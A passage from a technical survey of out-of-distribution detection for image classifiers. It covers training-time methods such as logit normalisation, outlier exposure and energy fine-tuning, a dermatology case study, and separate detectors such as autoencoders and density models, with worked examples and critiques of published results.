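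In the basic version, c often drifts to 1 for every image as training progresses and stops being informative. DeVries and Taylor therefore adjust λ after every step to keep the average of −log c near a fixed budget. A budget of 0.3, for example, corresponds to a typical c of about 0.74. They found that budgets between 0.1 and 1 gave similar detection results. They also give hints on only half the images in each batch, because otherwise the network sometimes relies on them instead of learning difficult boundaries.

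Overfitting also leaves the branch with no mistakes to learn from, because a large network soon classifies all of a small training set correctly. DeVries and Taylor crop and flip the training images and mask out random regions, so that some images stay difficult to classify.

At test time the network gets no hints, and the detector flags an image if c is at or below a threshold. DeVries and Taylor also borrow ODIN's step of first changing the pixels slightly, here in the direction that raises c. They suggest setting the threshold with misclassified ID images instead of outliers, which helps when no outliers are available.

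Both the branch and this shortcut rely on unknown inputs resembling those the classifier gets wrong. On a toy dataset with two overlapping classes, c was low where the classes overlapped and high where only one class was present. The loss trains c to behave this way, but that doesn't guarantee a low c on unfamiliar inputs. A new kind of object whose features fall well inside the "dog" region could get a high c. A difficult but familiar image can also get a low c, just as it can get a low softmax score.

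### Changing how the network computes its logits

Generalized ODIN splits each logit into a class-specific part $h_k$ and a divisor g that all the classes share:

$$z_k(x) = \frac{h_k(x)}{g(x)}$$

The class part can be, for example, the cosine similarity between the features and a weight vector for the class. An extra layer with one output computes g, which lies between 0 and 1. The design imitates a rule of probability:

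$$P(\text{class } k \mid \text{ID}, x) = \frac{P(\text{class } k \text{ and ID} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)}$$

An ordinary classifier estimates only the left-hand side, which assumes that the input is ID. The numerator on the right should be low for an unknown input, so the detector uses either the largest $h_k$ or $g$ as its score.

Suppose a familiar image has class parts 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 and a divisor of 0.1, while an unknown one has class parts 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 and a divisor of 0.05. Both get logits of 9, 1 and 1, so any score from the previous section that uses only logits is the same for both. But the largest class part is 0.9 for the familiar image and 0.45 for the unknown one.

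The weakness is that the training loss uses only ID images and depends only on the quotient. If $h_k$ and $g$ both halve, the loss stays the same, so nothing forces $g$ to behave like the probability of being ID, and only experiments can show whether it does. Macêdo and Ludermir (2021), in *Enhanced Isotropy Maximization Loss*, also question the published results. Generalized ODIN sets its pixel perturbation using only ID images, but on the CIFAR datasets those images were also used in the final test, so the detection rates may be too high.

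Logit normalisation addresses a different problem, which is that the usual loss keeps rewarding larger logits even after the classifier has the right answer. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 67%. Doubling them raises that to 87%, and doubling them again raises it to 98%, though the evidence for each class relative to the others hasn't changed. Logit normalisation removes this incentive by dividing the logits by their overall length during training:

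$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{z_y/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau \lVert z \rVert)}}$$

Here y is the correct class. Scaling up all the logits no longer lowers the loss, so training has to improve their relative sizes. The constant τ must be small. With ten classes, the top logit of a vector of length one can exceed all the others by at most 1.05, which would limit its probability to 24% if τ were 1. Setting τ to 0.04 increases that lead to 26, which allows a probability of almost 100%. The trained network can then use the plain softmax score to detect OOD inputs. According to *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025), logit normalisation substantially improves how well post-hoc scores separate ID from OOD inputs.

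The isotropy maximisation loss, or IsoMax, replaces the final linear layer with one learned point, called a prototype, for each class. The closer an image's features are to a prototype, the more probable that class becomes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IsoMax}} = -\log \frac{e^{-E\,\lVert h - p_y \rVert}}{\sum_j e^{-E\,\lVert h - p_j \rVert}}$$

In this formula, h is the feature vector and $p_j$ is the prototype of class j. The constant E is 10 during training and is removed when computing the probabilities used for detection. Suppose an image is at distances of 0.4, 1.2 and 1.3 from three prototypes. During training, the closest class gets a probability above 99.9%, so there is little pressure on the network to push the distances further apart. At test time, without E, that class gets only 54%. The predicted class is the same, but its probability is no longer close to 100%, so the spread of the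 probabilities (their entropy) can serve as a detection score.

Macêdo and Ludermir found that in this version, images with short feature vectors tend to get high entropy and so look like outliers, whatever they show. Their enhanced version scales features and prototypes to length one, multiplies the distances by a learned constant, and uses the distance to the nearest prototype as the score, which the network already computes to classify the image. This score resembles the Mahalanobis score, except that the prototypes are learned during training instead of computed as averages afterwards. Macêdo and Ludermir keep E at 10 for every dataset and network, so their method has nothing to tune.

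### Rotation prediction as an extra task

A network can also learn more about its known classes from a task that needs no extra labels. In rotation prediction, the training procedure rotates images by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and an extra four-way output predicts the angle. The network then has to learn what a dog or a truck looks like the right way up, which may involve details it could ignore when only telling dogs from trucks. Denipitiyage and colleagues describe the benefit as more diverse features.

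To test an image, the detector runs all four rotated copies through the network and averages the losses of the angle predictions. If the network gives each correct angle a probability of 90%, the average loss is 0.11. If each probability is only 40%, the average loss is 0.92, which suggests the image is less like the training data. The detector combines the average loss with a score from the class probabilities.

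How well this works depends on what the images show. A photograph of gravel or a plankton cell under a microscope often has no right way up, so the network may do badly on familiar images too. It may also do well on unknown objects that have an obvious top and bottom. A network trained on dogs and horses could probably tell that a sheep was upside down.

### Recent methods: BootOOD, RankOOD and background features

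Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *BootOOD*, create artificial outliers by mixing the features of two images from different classes. They first train the classifier in the ordinary way until it approaches neural collapse, which took about 70 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10. At full collapse, all class means are at the same distance m from the overall mean and at equal angles from one another. A mixture of two class means is always closer to the centre. If a share a comes from one class and the rest from the other, its distance d from the centre is given by

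$$d^2 = m^2\left[1 - 2a(1-a)\,\frac{C}{C-1}\right]$$

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and an equal mix, d is exactly two thirds of m. The mixture of a dog and a truck is therefore well inside the sphere on which real dogs and trucks lie.

In a second phase of training, an extra output called the radius head helps arrange the mixed features on a few spheres closer to the centre. A loss term also discourages these features from pointing towards any known class. The network still trains on real images with the ordinary classification loss. After training, Wang and colleagues discard the radius head and apply a post-hoc score to the retrained network.

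As the theory predicts, the length of the feature vector was the best of five such scores on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 92.4% on near-OOD images. But on CIFAR-100 the same score reached only 43%, worse than guessing, and the entropy of the softmax probabilities did best, at 83%. With the best score for each dataset, BootOOD beat the strongest post-hoc method in its comparison by about one point on CIFAR-10 and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100.

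The CIFAR-100 result is hard to reconcile with the explanation, because Wang and colleagues also report that OOD images on that dataset have clearly shorter feature vectors than ID images, with little overlap. Length should therefore have been a good score. The printed algorithm also casts doubt on the explanation, because it scales every mixed feature to length one before measuring its distance from the centre, which removes the shrinkage that the derivation relies on. Removing the radius losses lowered AUROC on CIFAR-100 by 4.2%, so they do seem to matter, but perhaps not for the stated reason.

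Wang and colleagues say they chose the score for each dataset using validation data that contained only ID images. An operator with no outliers can't tell from such data which score detects OOD images best, and could easily pick the one that fails.

RankOOD uses the order of all the logits. For a picture of a dog, "cat" often comes second and "truck" near the bottom. An unknown object may also get a high logit for "dog", but its other logits are less likely to follow this order.

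Denipitiyage and colleagues start with a trained classifier and count how often it places each class at each rank. In their four-class example, the classifier ranks class 1 second for 80 of 100 images of class 2, class 3 third for 75 and class 4 last for 80. The typical order is therefore 2, 1, 3, 4. With many classes the counts are messier, and an optimisation step picks the best order that uses no class twice.

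They then train a new classifier to reproduce these orders as well as the correct labels. The added loss is the negative log of the probability of the expected order π:

$$P(\pi \mid z) = \prod_{i} \frac{e^{z_{\pi_i}}}{\sum_{j \ge i} e^{z_{\pi_j}}}$$

The first factor is the ordinary softmax probability of the top class. The next is the probability of the second class once the top one is excluded, and so on. Suppose the expected order for the classifier in the previous section is dog, cat, truck. Input A, with logits of 6, 5 and −11, gets 73.1% for the first factor and almost 100% for the second, or 73% overall. Input B, with logits of 4, −2 and −2, gets 99.5% and then only 50%, because "cat" and "truck" are tied, or about 50% overall. So A fits the expected order better, even though B has the higher softmax score.

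At test time, RankOOD compares each logit with a typical value for its rank, penalises classes that are out of order, and combines the results in a weighted sum. It fits the weights by linear regression on validation data that include OOD images, so the full score needs outlier data even though training does not.

RankOOD's AUROC on near-OOD images averaged 85.4% over three ID datasets, against 84.4% for the best post-hoc method in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 alone, nearest neighbours on an ordinary classifier did slightly better. A test with CIFAR-10 as ID and house numbers as OOD helps separate the effect of the training from that of the score. The plain softmax score had an FPR95 (counting ID as positive) of 24% on an ordinary classifier and about 15% on the retrained one, while the full RankOOD score had 12%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the training, which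 needs no outliers.

Ye, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take their artificial outliers from the training images. A convolutional network divides an image into a grid and computes a feature vector for each cell, and Ye and colleagues apply the classifier to each vector separately. If the classifier gives "bird" a very low probability for a cell of a bird photograph (below 10% on CIFAR-10, below 1% on other datasets), they treat that cell as background, such as branches or sky. They then fine-tune the network to keep these background vectors short, and detect outliers using the energy score with ReAct.

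This method should help when a network responds to familiar scenery in an unfamiliar picture, but it helps less with an unknown bird on a familiar branch. Many of the OOD images in Ye and colleagues' tests showed scenes or textures, which are almost all background, so the tests suit the method particularly well.

### What each method adds and what a team must retrain

| Method | Added to the network | What must be retrained |
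|---|---|---|
| Null space analysis | Nothing, only a loss term | The fully connected layers that the term covers |
| Confidence branch | One or more layers ending in a single output | The whole network |
| Generalized ODIN | A layer for the divisor | The whole network |
| Logit normalisation | Nothing | The whole network |
| Isotropy maximisation | Prototypes in place of the final linear layer | The whole network |
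| Rotation prediction | An output for the four angles | The whole network |
| BootOOD | A radius head, discarded after training | The whole network, in a second phase |
| RankOOD | Nothing | The whole network, after training a first one to find the orders |
| Background features | Nothing | The whole network, but only for 10 to 30 more epochs |

Macêdo and Ludermir argue that the retraining often adds no extra work, because most teams have their own data and must train or fine-tune a network anyway. They may as well use a better loss, and they can still add a post-hoc score afterwards. This argument is good for a new classifier but much weaker for one already in use, since retraining can change any of its predictions and the team would have to test it again from the beginning.

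A frozen encoder limits the options further. In the plankton study, for example, the only trained part was a linear layer on top of DINOv2. A team with this setup could still add a confidence branch or switch to prototypes, but neither would change the features. Logit normalisation, BootOOD and the background method work largely by reshaping features, so they would have little effect unless the team also fine-tuned the encoder.

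## Training detection into the classifier with outlier data

Outlier data give a network real examples of inputs to reject. These can be photographs of other objects, text from another source or, in a hospital, cases of diseases too rare to have their own class. No collection will include every kind of outlier the network later receives, so the approach only works if a network that learns to reject some kinds also rejects kinds that were not in its training data.

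Four designs train on outliers in different ways. In their formulas, x is an ID training image with correct class y, x′ is an outlier, $p_k$ is the softmax probability of class k, and λ is the weight of the added terms.

### Four losses

Outlier exposure keeps the classifier's K outputs and trains it to give every class the same probability on outliers:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \lambda \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

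With ten classes, the sum divided by K contributes least to the loss, 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If the network gives one class 91% and the other nine 1% each, the contribution rises to 4.15. Almost all of that comes from the nine small probabilities, so the loss mostly penalizes the network for assigning very low probabilities to classes.

Hendrycks and colleagues set λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text, and fine-tuned most of their image classifiers for ten epochs. Training from scratch with outliers could work better. They also used outliers to train the confidence branch of DeVries and Taylor, adding a term that lowers the branch's output on outliers. On CIFAR-10, this raised the branch's average AUROC from 87% to 94%.

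A background class gives the outliers an output of their own. The softmax covers K + 1 classes, and the extra class is the correct label for every outlier:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \lambda \log p_{K+1}(x')$$

The probabilities of the known classes no longer have to sum to one, because the network can assign some probability to a background class that means "none of these". The detector can score an input by either one minus the background probability or the largest probability among the known classes, and these two scores can rank inputs differently.

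Energy fine-tuning keeps the K outputs and trains the energy score S directly. The usual loss leaves the overall level of the logits free, and Liu and colleagues use that freedom to push ID images above one margin, a, and outliers below another, b:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\left[\max(0,\; a - S(x))^2 + \max(0,\; S(x') - b)^2\right]$$

For CIFAR-10, a was set to 23, b to 5 and λ to 0.1. Before any fine-tuning, the CIFAR-10 image and the house number from the earlier example had energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. If the house number were an outlier in the training set, the penalties before weighting would be about 139 for the CIFAR-10 image and 4.5 for the house number, so they would mainly push up the CIFAR-10 image's score.

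The paper's main text swaps the candidate values for the two margins, so an implementation should use the values in the appendix. With the swapped values, such as a = 5 and b = 23, the loss would be zero for every score between 5 and 23, for both ID images and outliers. Liu and colleagues also tried a single margin on the difference between the two scores. The difference settled during training but the scores themselves did not, and training was less stable.

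Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a fourth design, in which a classifier and a discriminator share one network. The network has K + 1 outputs, as with a background class, but the softmax covers only the first K. A sigmoid function turns the last output into a separate probability d that the input is in-distribution:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y(x) \; - \; \log d(x) \; - \; \lambda \log\left(1 - d(x')\right)$$

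The two tasks affect each other only through their shared weights, and sharing them helped both tasks in the researchers' experiments. The discriminator can also learn from ID images without class labels. A hospital with many unlabelled scans of known diseases could use them all to train d, whereas outlier exposure and the background class cannot use them directly.

### What an ideal network would estimate

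Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the four losses, despite their different forms, lead to combinations of the same two quantities. One is $p(i \mid x)$, the probability that x is in-distribution. The other is $p(y \mid x, i)$, the probability of class y given that x is in-distribution.

Suppose the training data are a mixture of ID images and outliers in proportions $p(i)$ and $p(o)$. By Bayes' rule,

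$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid i)\,p(i)}{p(x \mid i)\,p(i) + p(x \mid o)\,p(o)}$$

If there are as many outliers as ID images, and images like x are four times as common among the ID images as among the outliers, then $p(i \mid x)$ is 0.8. The weight λ changes the effective mixture. Setting it to 0.5 in outlier exposure has the same effect as using one outlier for every two ID images.

For every input, an ideal network gives the output with the lowest expected loss. With the log losses above, that output is the average target for that input. This is enough to derive three of the designs.

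- The discriminator's target is 1 for ID images and 0 for outliers. The average is $p(i \mid x)$, so that is the ideal value of d.
- With a background class, the average target for known class k is $p(i \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, i)$. For the background class it is $1 - p(i \mid x)$.
- Under outlier exposure, ID images have their correct class as the target and outliers have 1/K for every class. The ideal probability of class k is therefore $p(i \mid x)\,p(k \mid x, i) + (1 - p(i \mid x))/K$.

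Energy fine-tuning uses squared penalties, which pull the score towards 23 with weight $p(i \mid x)$ and towards 5 with weight $1 - p(i \mid x)$. The total penalty is lowest at the weighted average:

$$S(x) = 23\,p(i \mid x) + 5\left(1 - p(i \mid x)\right) = 5 + 18\,p(i \mid x)$$

The class probabilities don't constrain the energy score, since the network can reach any score by adding a constant to all the logits. The ideal energy score is therefore $p(i \mid x)$ on a different scale, and it ranks inputs in the same order.

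These results give three scores:

$$s_1(x) = p(i \mid x)$$

$$s_2(x) = p(i \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x, i)$$

$$s_3(x) = p(i \mid x)\left[\max_y p(y \mid x, i) - \frac{1}{K}\right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

The last is the largest class probability under outlier exposure, with the terms rearranged.

| Design | Score it uses |
|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | $s_3$, from the largest class probability |
| Background class | $s_1$, from the background probability, or $s_2$, from the largest known-class probability |
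| Energy fine-tuning | $s_1$, on a different scale |
| Shared discriminator | $s_1$, from the discriminator alone, or $s_2$ or $s_3$, by combining it with the classifier |

A background-class network can also produce $s_3$, by adding a share 1/K of the background probability to the largest known-class probability.

### When the three scores disagree

Suppose a classifier with ten classes receives two inputs. Input A is very likely to be in-distribution but lies between two classes. Input B looks more like the outlier data, but if it is in-distribution, its class is almost certain.

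| Input | $p(i \mid x)$ | Top class probability, if ID | $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.61 |

A looks more in-distribution than B under $s_1$, but less so under $s_2$ and $s_3$. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, $s_1$ would accept both inputs, while the other two scores would reject A.

If the unknown inputs encountered in use come from the same distribution as the outlier data, no score can separate them from ID inputs better than $s_1$. Usually they come from a different distribution, and $p(i \mid x)$ may then be of little help in detecting them. The classifier's confidence provides extra evidence that depends less on which outliers the team collected. However, $s_2$ and $s_3$, like the ordinary softmax score, are also low for familiar images that are hard to classify.

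The gap between $s_2$ and $s_3$ matters in an example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, though it looks small in the table. Suppose a classifier has to name which of 20 countries issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin differs by country, and the other is the same everywhere. The outlier data are pictures of poker chips.

For a photograph of the common side, the best possible classifier gives each country 5%. Outlier exposure trains the network to give each country 5% for a poker chip too, so the score $s_3$ is 0.05 for both and doesn't separate the coin from the chip. The score $s_1$ is close to 1 for the coin and close to 0 for the chip. The score $s_2$ is 0.05 for the coin and close to 0 for the chip, and this narrow gap is enough to rank them correctly.

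The example is artificial, but the problem could arise wherever many ID inputs, such as blurred photographs, don't contain enough information to identify the class. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend $s_2$, with either a background class or a shared discriminator, as the safest choice when little is known about future inputs. They add that $s_2$ may be worse than $s_3$ in situations not yet found.

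### Why trained networks differ from ideal ones

The derivations assume that the network reaches the lowest possible expected loss on every input. A real network trains on a limited number of examples for a limited time. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that convergence to the ideal can be infinitely slow, and that each method may have its own tendencies during training.

The problem is worst for inputs unlike anything in either training set. If neither the ID images nor the outliers include anything like a jellyfish, for example, the loss barely constrains the network's output for a photograph of one, even though $p(i \mid x)$ may be defined there in theory. The output then depends on how the network generalises, which the loss, architecture and training schedule can all affect.

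One of their experiments shows that two methods that are equivalent in theory can give very different results after training. They prove that a perfect model of how probable an image is under the ID distribution ranks inputs in the same order as a perfect discriminator between ID images and uniform random noise. They then compared trained versions of both, using CIFAR-10 as ID, and each separated CIFAR-10 from noise perfectly. But on house numbers, the discriminator had an AUROC of 71%, while PixelCNN++, a model that estimates image probabilities, had 7%. On photographs of classrooms, the discriminator had 35% and PixelCNN++ had 89%.

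Random noise is an extreme choice of outlier, and the four designs above behaved much more alike when the researchers trained them in the same way on natural photographs. A team can still use the theory to see which information a score can contain and to predict failures like the one with the coins, but not to determine which trained network will detect more out-of-distribution inputs.

### Choosing the outlier data

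Real images have worked better as outliers than artificial ones. When Hendrycks and colleagues used ID images with added noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. They also tested outliers from a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. Training a CIFAR-10 classifier with these raised its average AUROC from 88% to 90%, while fine-tuning the same classifier on real photographs raised it to 97%.

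The variety of the outlier data matters more than its quantity. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Hendrycks and colleagues drew the outliers from some of the classes of CIFAR-100. The area under the precision-recall curve, a measure of detection that accounts for how rare OOD inputs are, was 78.5% with ten outlier classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and further classes added almost nothing. Using the ten classes of CIFAR-10 as outliers hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier. A sample of 50,000 images from a collection of 80 million worked nearly as well as the larger samples the researchers normally used.

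The training outliers don't have to resemble the unknown inputs the classifier later receives. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs. It matters more that the outliers resemble the ID data in everything except content, because otherwise the network can learn to separate the two by an irrelevant difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that if outliers were resized by a different method from ID images, a discriminator could reach 100% accuracy in training and then fail on every new kind of outlier. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues found that processing outlier sentences to look more like ID sentences significantly improved detection.

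Results from Bitterwolf and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. All the networks below used CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as the test outliers. The figures are FPR95 with ID as the positive class, and the background-class networks use $s_2$.

| Outlier data | Ordinary classifier | With a background class |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 63% | 62% |
| OpenImages | 60% | 55% |
| 80 Million Tiny Images | 63% | 24% |

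(The networks in the OpenImages row also had stronger data augmentation, which is why the ordinary classifier's figure is slightly different.)

House numbers are so easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10 that learning to reject them was almost useless here. OpenImages, a large set of varied photographs, helped a little. Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web, helped enormously, but the makers of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 took their images from the same collection.

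Two things could explain the gain. The Tiny Images outliers look like the test outliers, which could inflate the result. They also look like the ID images, so the network can't rely on differences in style and has to learn about content. If the second explanation is right, an operator could get the same benefit by collecting outliers with the same camera and software as the ID images. It seems to account for a good part of the gain, since training on Tiny Images still cut FPR95 from 66% to 25% when the test outliers were OpenImages photographs, which come from a different source.

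Tiny Images is no longer an option for new work, because its creators withdrew it after other researchers found offensive pictures in it. Detection results from papers that used it may be hard to match with other outlier data.

### Keeping the outliers separate

A team now needs a third set of outliers for training, in addition to the sets for tuning and the final test. Two of these sets may overlap by containing the same image, different images of the same class, or different classes from the same source.

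To avoid shared images, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every CIFAR picture from Tiny Images before training. For larger photographs, they used a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes and removed the images belonging to the standard 1,000-class version. Neither step removes similarities in style between datasets from the same source, so at least one test set should again come from a different source.

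The outlier data may also contain the known classes. Removing copies of the CIFAR images from a web collection does not remove all its other images of dogs and trucks. The formula for $p(i \mid x)$ gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose dogs make up 10% of the ID images and the two sets have equal weight. If 1% of the outliers are also dogs, the ideal $p(i \mid x)$ for a typical dog image is 0.10/(0.10 + 0.01), or about 0.91. If 5% are dogs, it falls to 0.67. A network that learned these probabilities would score dogs as less likely to be ID than the other known classes, and a single threshold would reject more of them.

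### A skin-condition classifier with 68 outlier classes

Medical data often include natural outliers because clinics see many conditions too rarely to train a class for each. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Guha Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used 14,427 past cases from 17 sites in California and Hawaii. Medical assistants had taken up to six photographs per case with ordinary digital cameras. The study tested the detector on these past cases, not in a working clinic.

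The 26 conditions with at least 100 cases became the known classes. The other 199 conditions, about 22% of all cases, were the outliers. The researchers put 68 of these conditions in the training set, 66 in the validation set and 65 in the test set, and balanced the sets for skin type and the severity of the conditions. No patient or outlier condition appeared in more than one set, which made the test stricter than use in a clinic, where some of the rare cases would be conditions the detector had trained on.

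A single background class would have to cover 68 conditions as different as burns, tattoos and hairy tongue. Guha Roy and colleagues instead gave each condition its own output, for 94 outputs in total, even though some of the rare conditions had only one or two training cases. They then added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_{\text{condition}}(x) \; - \; \lambda \log p_{\text{group}}(x)$$

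The first term uses the probability of the exact condition. The second uses the total probability of its group, which is either the 26 known conditions or the 68 rare ones. Suppose the correct condition is a rare one, and the network gives it 10%, the other rare conditions 60% between them and the known conditions 30%. The first term is 2.30, because the exact condition has only 10% of the probability. The second is 0.36 before weighting, because the correct group has 70%. The exact rare condition doesn't matter at test time, since none of the 68 appears in the test set. The detector uses only the total probability of the rare group.

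The table shows the average AUROC over five training runs, all starting from the same pretrained network.

| Training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| No outliers, softmax score | 72.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.9% |
| One background class | 75.6% |
| 68 outlier classes | 78.3% |
| 68 outlier classes and the group term (λ = 0.1) | 79.4% |

Splitting the background class accounts for more of the improvement than the group term, which adds 1.1 points, about as much as results vary between runs. The group term also needs a small weight. With λ = 1, AUROC dropped to 71.3%, below that of the classifier trained without outliers.

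Splitting the outliers into 68 classes would not help an ideal network, because their probabilities would add up to $1 - p(i \mid x)$, the same as a single background class would give. The improvement must therefore come from how a real network learns from 1,111 varied outlier cases. Guha Roy and colleagues suggest that a single class is a poor fit for such a mixture.

The weak result for outlier exposure is more surprising, since Hendrycks and colleagues had found it better than a reject class. The difference between $s_1$ and $s_3$ may explain part of it. The classifier named only about 70% of the known conditions correctly, so many familiar cases probably had no clear top class, and $s_3$ gives such cases lower scores. The background class used $s_1$, which doesn't. In addition, the training and test outliers were both rare skin conditions from the same clinics, which is close to the situation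 where $s_1$ is the best possible score.

AUROC rose with the number of outlier conditions used in training, from 73.1% with 17 conditions to 77.4% with 34, 78.7% with 51 and 79.4% with all 68. Guha Roy and colleagues see no plateau and expect further gains from more data, but each gain was smaller than the one before, and the last was within the variation between runs. The number of cases also rose, from 230 to 1,111, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more conditions from that of more cases.

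The best result, 83.0%, came from averaging five networks, which the researchers selected from 40 candidates using the validation set. This ensemble takes about five times the computation of a single network with a built-in detector. Its AUROC was 89.2% on the 64 test cases of high-risk conditions, which could cause permanent harm or death if untreated.

Guha Roy and colleagues also scored errors, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong diagnosis, including any diagnosis of a rare condition as a known one, and 0.5 for declining to diagnose a known condition. The total penalty was lowest at a threshold that caught 92% of the rare cases. But rare conditions made up 44% of the test set, twice their share of the full collection. With fewer rare cases, unnecessary rejections would make up more of the total penalty, so the best threshold for a clinic would probably reject fewer cases.

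### Later work on selecting and weighting outliers

The skin study separated its outliers by diagnosis. Several other methods keep the outliers in one group but choose which ones to train on, or how strongly to penalise each. *Gradient-Regularized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes three ways of choosing. NTOM picks outliers based on the confidence the network assigns them. POEM uses posterior sampling, which draws possible models in proportion to how plausible they are given the data. DOS clusters the outliers and uses the clusters to select a varied set.

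A large outlier collection usually has many images of some classes and few of others. *Balanced Energy Regularization Loss for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2023) adapts energy fine-tuning to give outliers from the common classes a wider margin and a larger penalty. This is the reverse of the usual remedy for unbalanced data, which gives the rare classes more weight.

Selecting difficult outliers can also make easy ones harder to detect. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on simple ones such as noise. A team that selects for difficulty should therefore keep some easy outliers in the training set, and some in the test set to check that the detector still catches them.

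## Building a separate detector

A separate detector has its own weights, so it can learn whatever task suits detection, even one unrelated to the classifier's classes.

| Detector | What it trains on | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Binary network | ID inputs and outlier data | Estimated probability that the input is ID |
| Autoencoder | ID inputs | How closely the model reproduces the input |
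| Density model | ID inputs | Likelihood of the input |
| Likelihood ratio | ID inputs and altered copies of them | Difference between two log-likelihoods |
| Diffusion model | ID inputs | How well the model removes added noise or restores the input |
| Foundation model | A large general collection | Distance to stored ID features, similarity to class names, or agreement with the classifier's label |

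### Binary networks

The most direct design is a network with a single output, which estimates the probability that an input is ID. It trains with the same two loss terms as the shared discriminator in the previous section, but shares no weights with the classifier. It can also fail in the same way, by learning an irrelevant difference between its two training sets.

*OpenGAN* (Kong and Ramanan, 2021) trained networks to distinguish Tiny ImageNet, the in-distribution data, from outliers drawn from CIFAR-10, house numbers, handwritten digits or street scenes, using one outlier dataset at a time. On images from the same dataset as the training outliers, AUROC was 99.9% every time. On the other three datasets it averaged 51%, no better than guessing. With street scenes as the training outliers, AUROC on handwritten digits was 10%, so the network rated a digit as more in-distribution than a Tiny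 ImageNet photograph nine times out of ten. Kong and Ramanan had resized every image to 64 by 64 pixels, and the blur from enlarging small pictures may have been one of the differences the networks learned.

More varied outliers help, but mostly with far-OOD inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate binary network to distinguish CIFAR-10 from OpenImages, and it reached an AUROC of 96% on house numbers but only 59% on CIFAR-100. A binary network doesn't have to learn to tell a dog from a horse, which may be why it misses unfamiliar animals and why sharing a network with a classifier helped.

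### Autoencoders

An autoencoder needs no outliers. Its first half compresses the input to a short code, and its second half tries to rebuild the input from the code. The score is the negative reconstruction error:

$$S(x) = -\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed input. The code is too small to hold every detail, so the model learns regularities of the training images and should be worse at reconstructing images that lack them.

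An autoencoder's reconstruction error can be low for unfamiliar inputs and high for familiar ones. An autoencoder trained on street scenes might rebuild an unfamiliar blank wall almost perfectly but lose most of the leaves on a familiar tree. The error depends on how complicated a picture is as well as how unusual it is.

Kong and Ramanan compared two scores from a BiGAN, a GAN with an added encoder that lets it reconstruct images. One score was reconstruction error, and the other came from the discriminator, which learns to tell real images from generated ones. They treated six of the ten house-number digits as known and four as unknown. On raw pixels, reconstruction error reached an AUROC of 82% and the discriminator 88%. On features from a classifier of the known digits, the figures rose to 98% and 99%. Changing the input therefore made more difference than changing the score. All four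 figures are probably too high, because the researchers seem to have used the same validation images both to choose the best version of each model and to test it.

### Density models and why likelihood misleads

A density model estimates how probable an input is under the training distribution. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN does this one value at a time, predicting each from the values before it:

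$$\log p(x) = \sum_{d} \log p(x_d \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{d-1})$$

A flow model such as Glow instead transforms the image reversibly into simple random noise, whose density is known exactly. Either way, the score is the log-likelihood, and a low value should mean the input is unlike the training data. Researchers proposed this as early as 1994.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that using a generative model's likelihood to detect out-of-distribution inputs can fail completely. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 bits and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 values, so the house numbers averaged about 3,300 fewer bits per image, even though the model had not trained on them. PixelCNN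 and a variational autoencoder (VAE), which estimates likelihood approximately, had the same problem. Stopping training early didn't help. The effect did not occur in reverse when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose each of the 3,072 values in a training image comes independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density is then a constant minus half the image's squared length:

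$$\log p(x) = \text{constant} - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$$

A typical training image has a squared length of about 3,072. A flat grey image, with every value at 0, has a squared length of 0, so its log-density is higher by 1,536 nats, or 0.72 bits per dimension. Yet practically no training image is flat grey, because the region near the centre, where density is highest, has very little volume. Images with half the usual contrast also have a higher log-density than typical images, by 0.54 bits per dimension.

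House numbers are smoother and lower in contrast than CIFAR-10 photographs, which raises their likelihood in much the same way. Nalisnick and colleagues analyzed a simplified kind of flow mathematically and also traced the gap to the location and variance of the data and the curvature of the model. Flagging unusually high likelihoods as well as low ones would catch many house numbers, but not an unknown object with an average likelihood.

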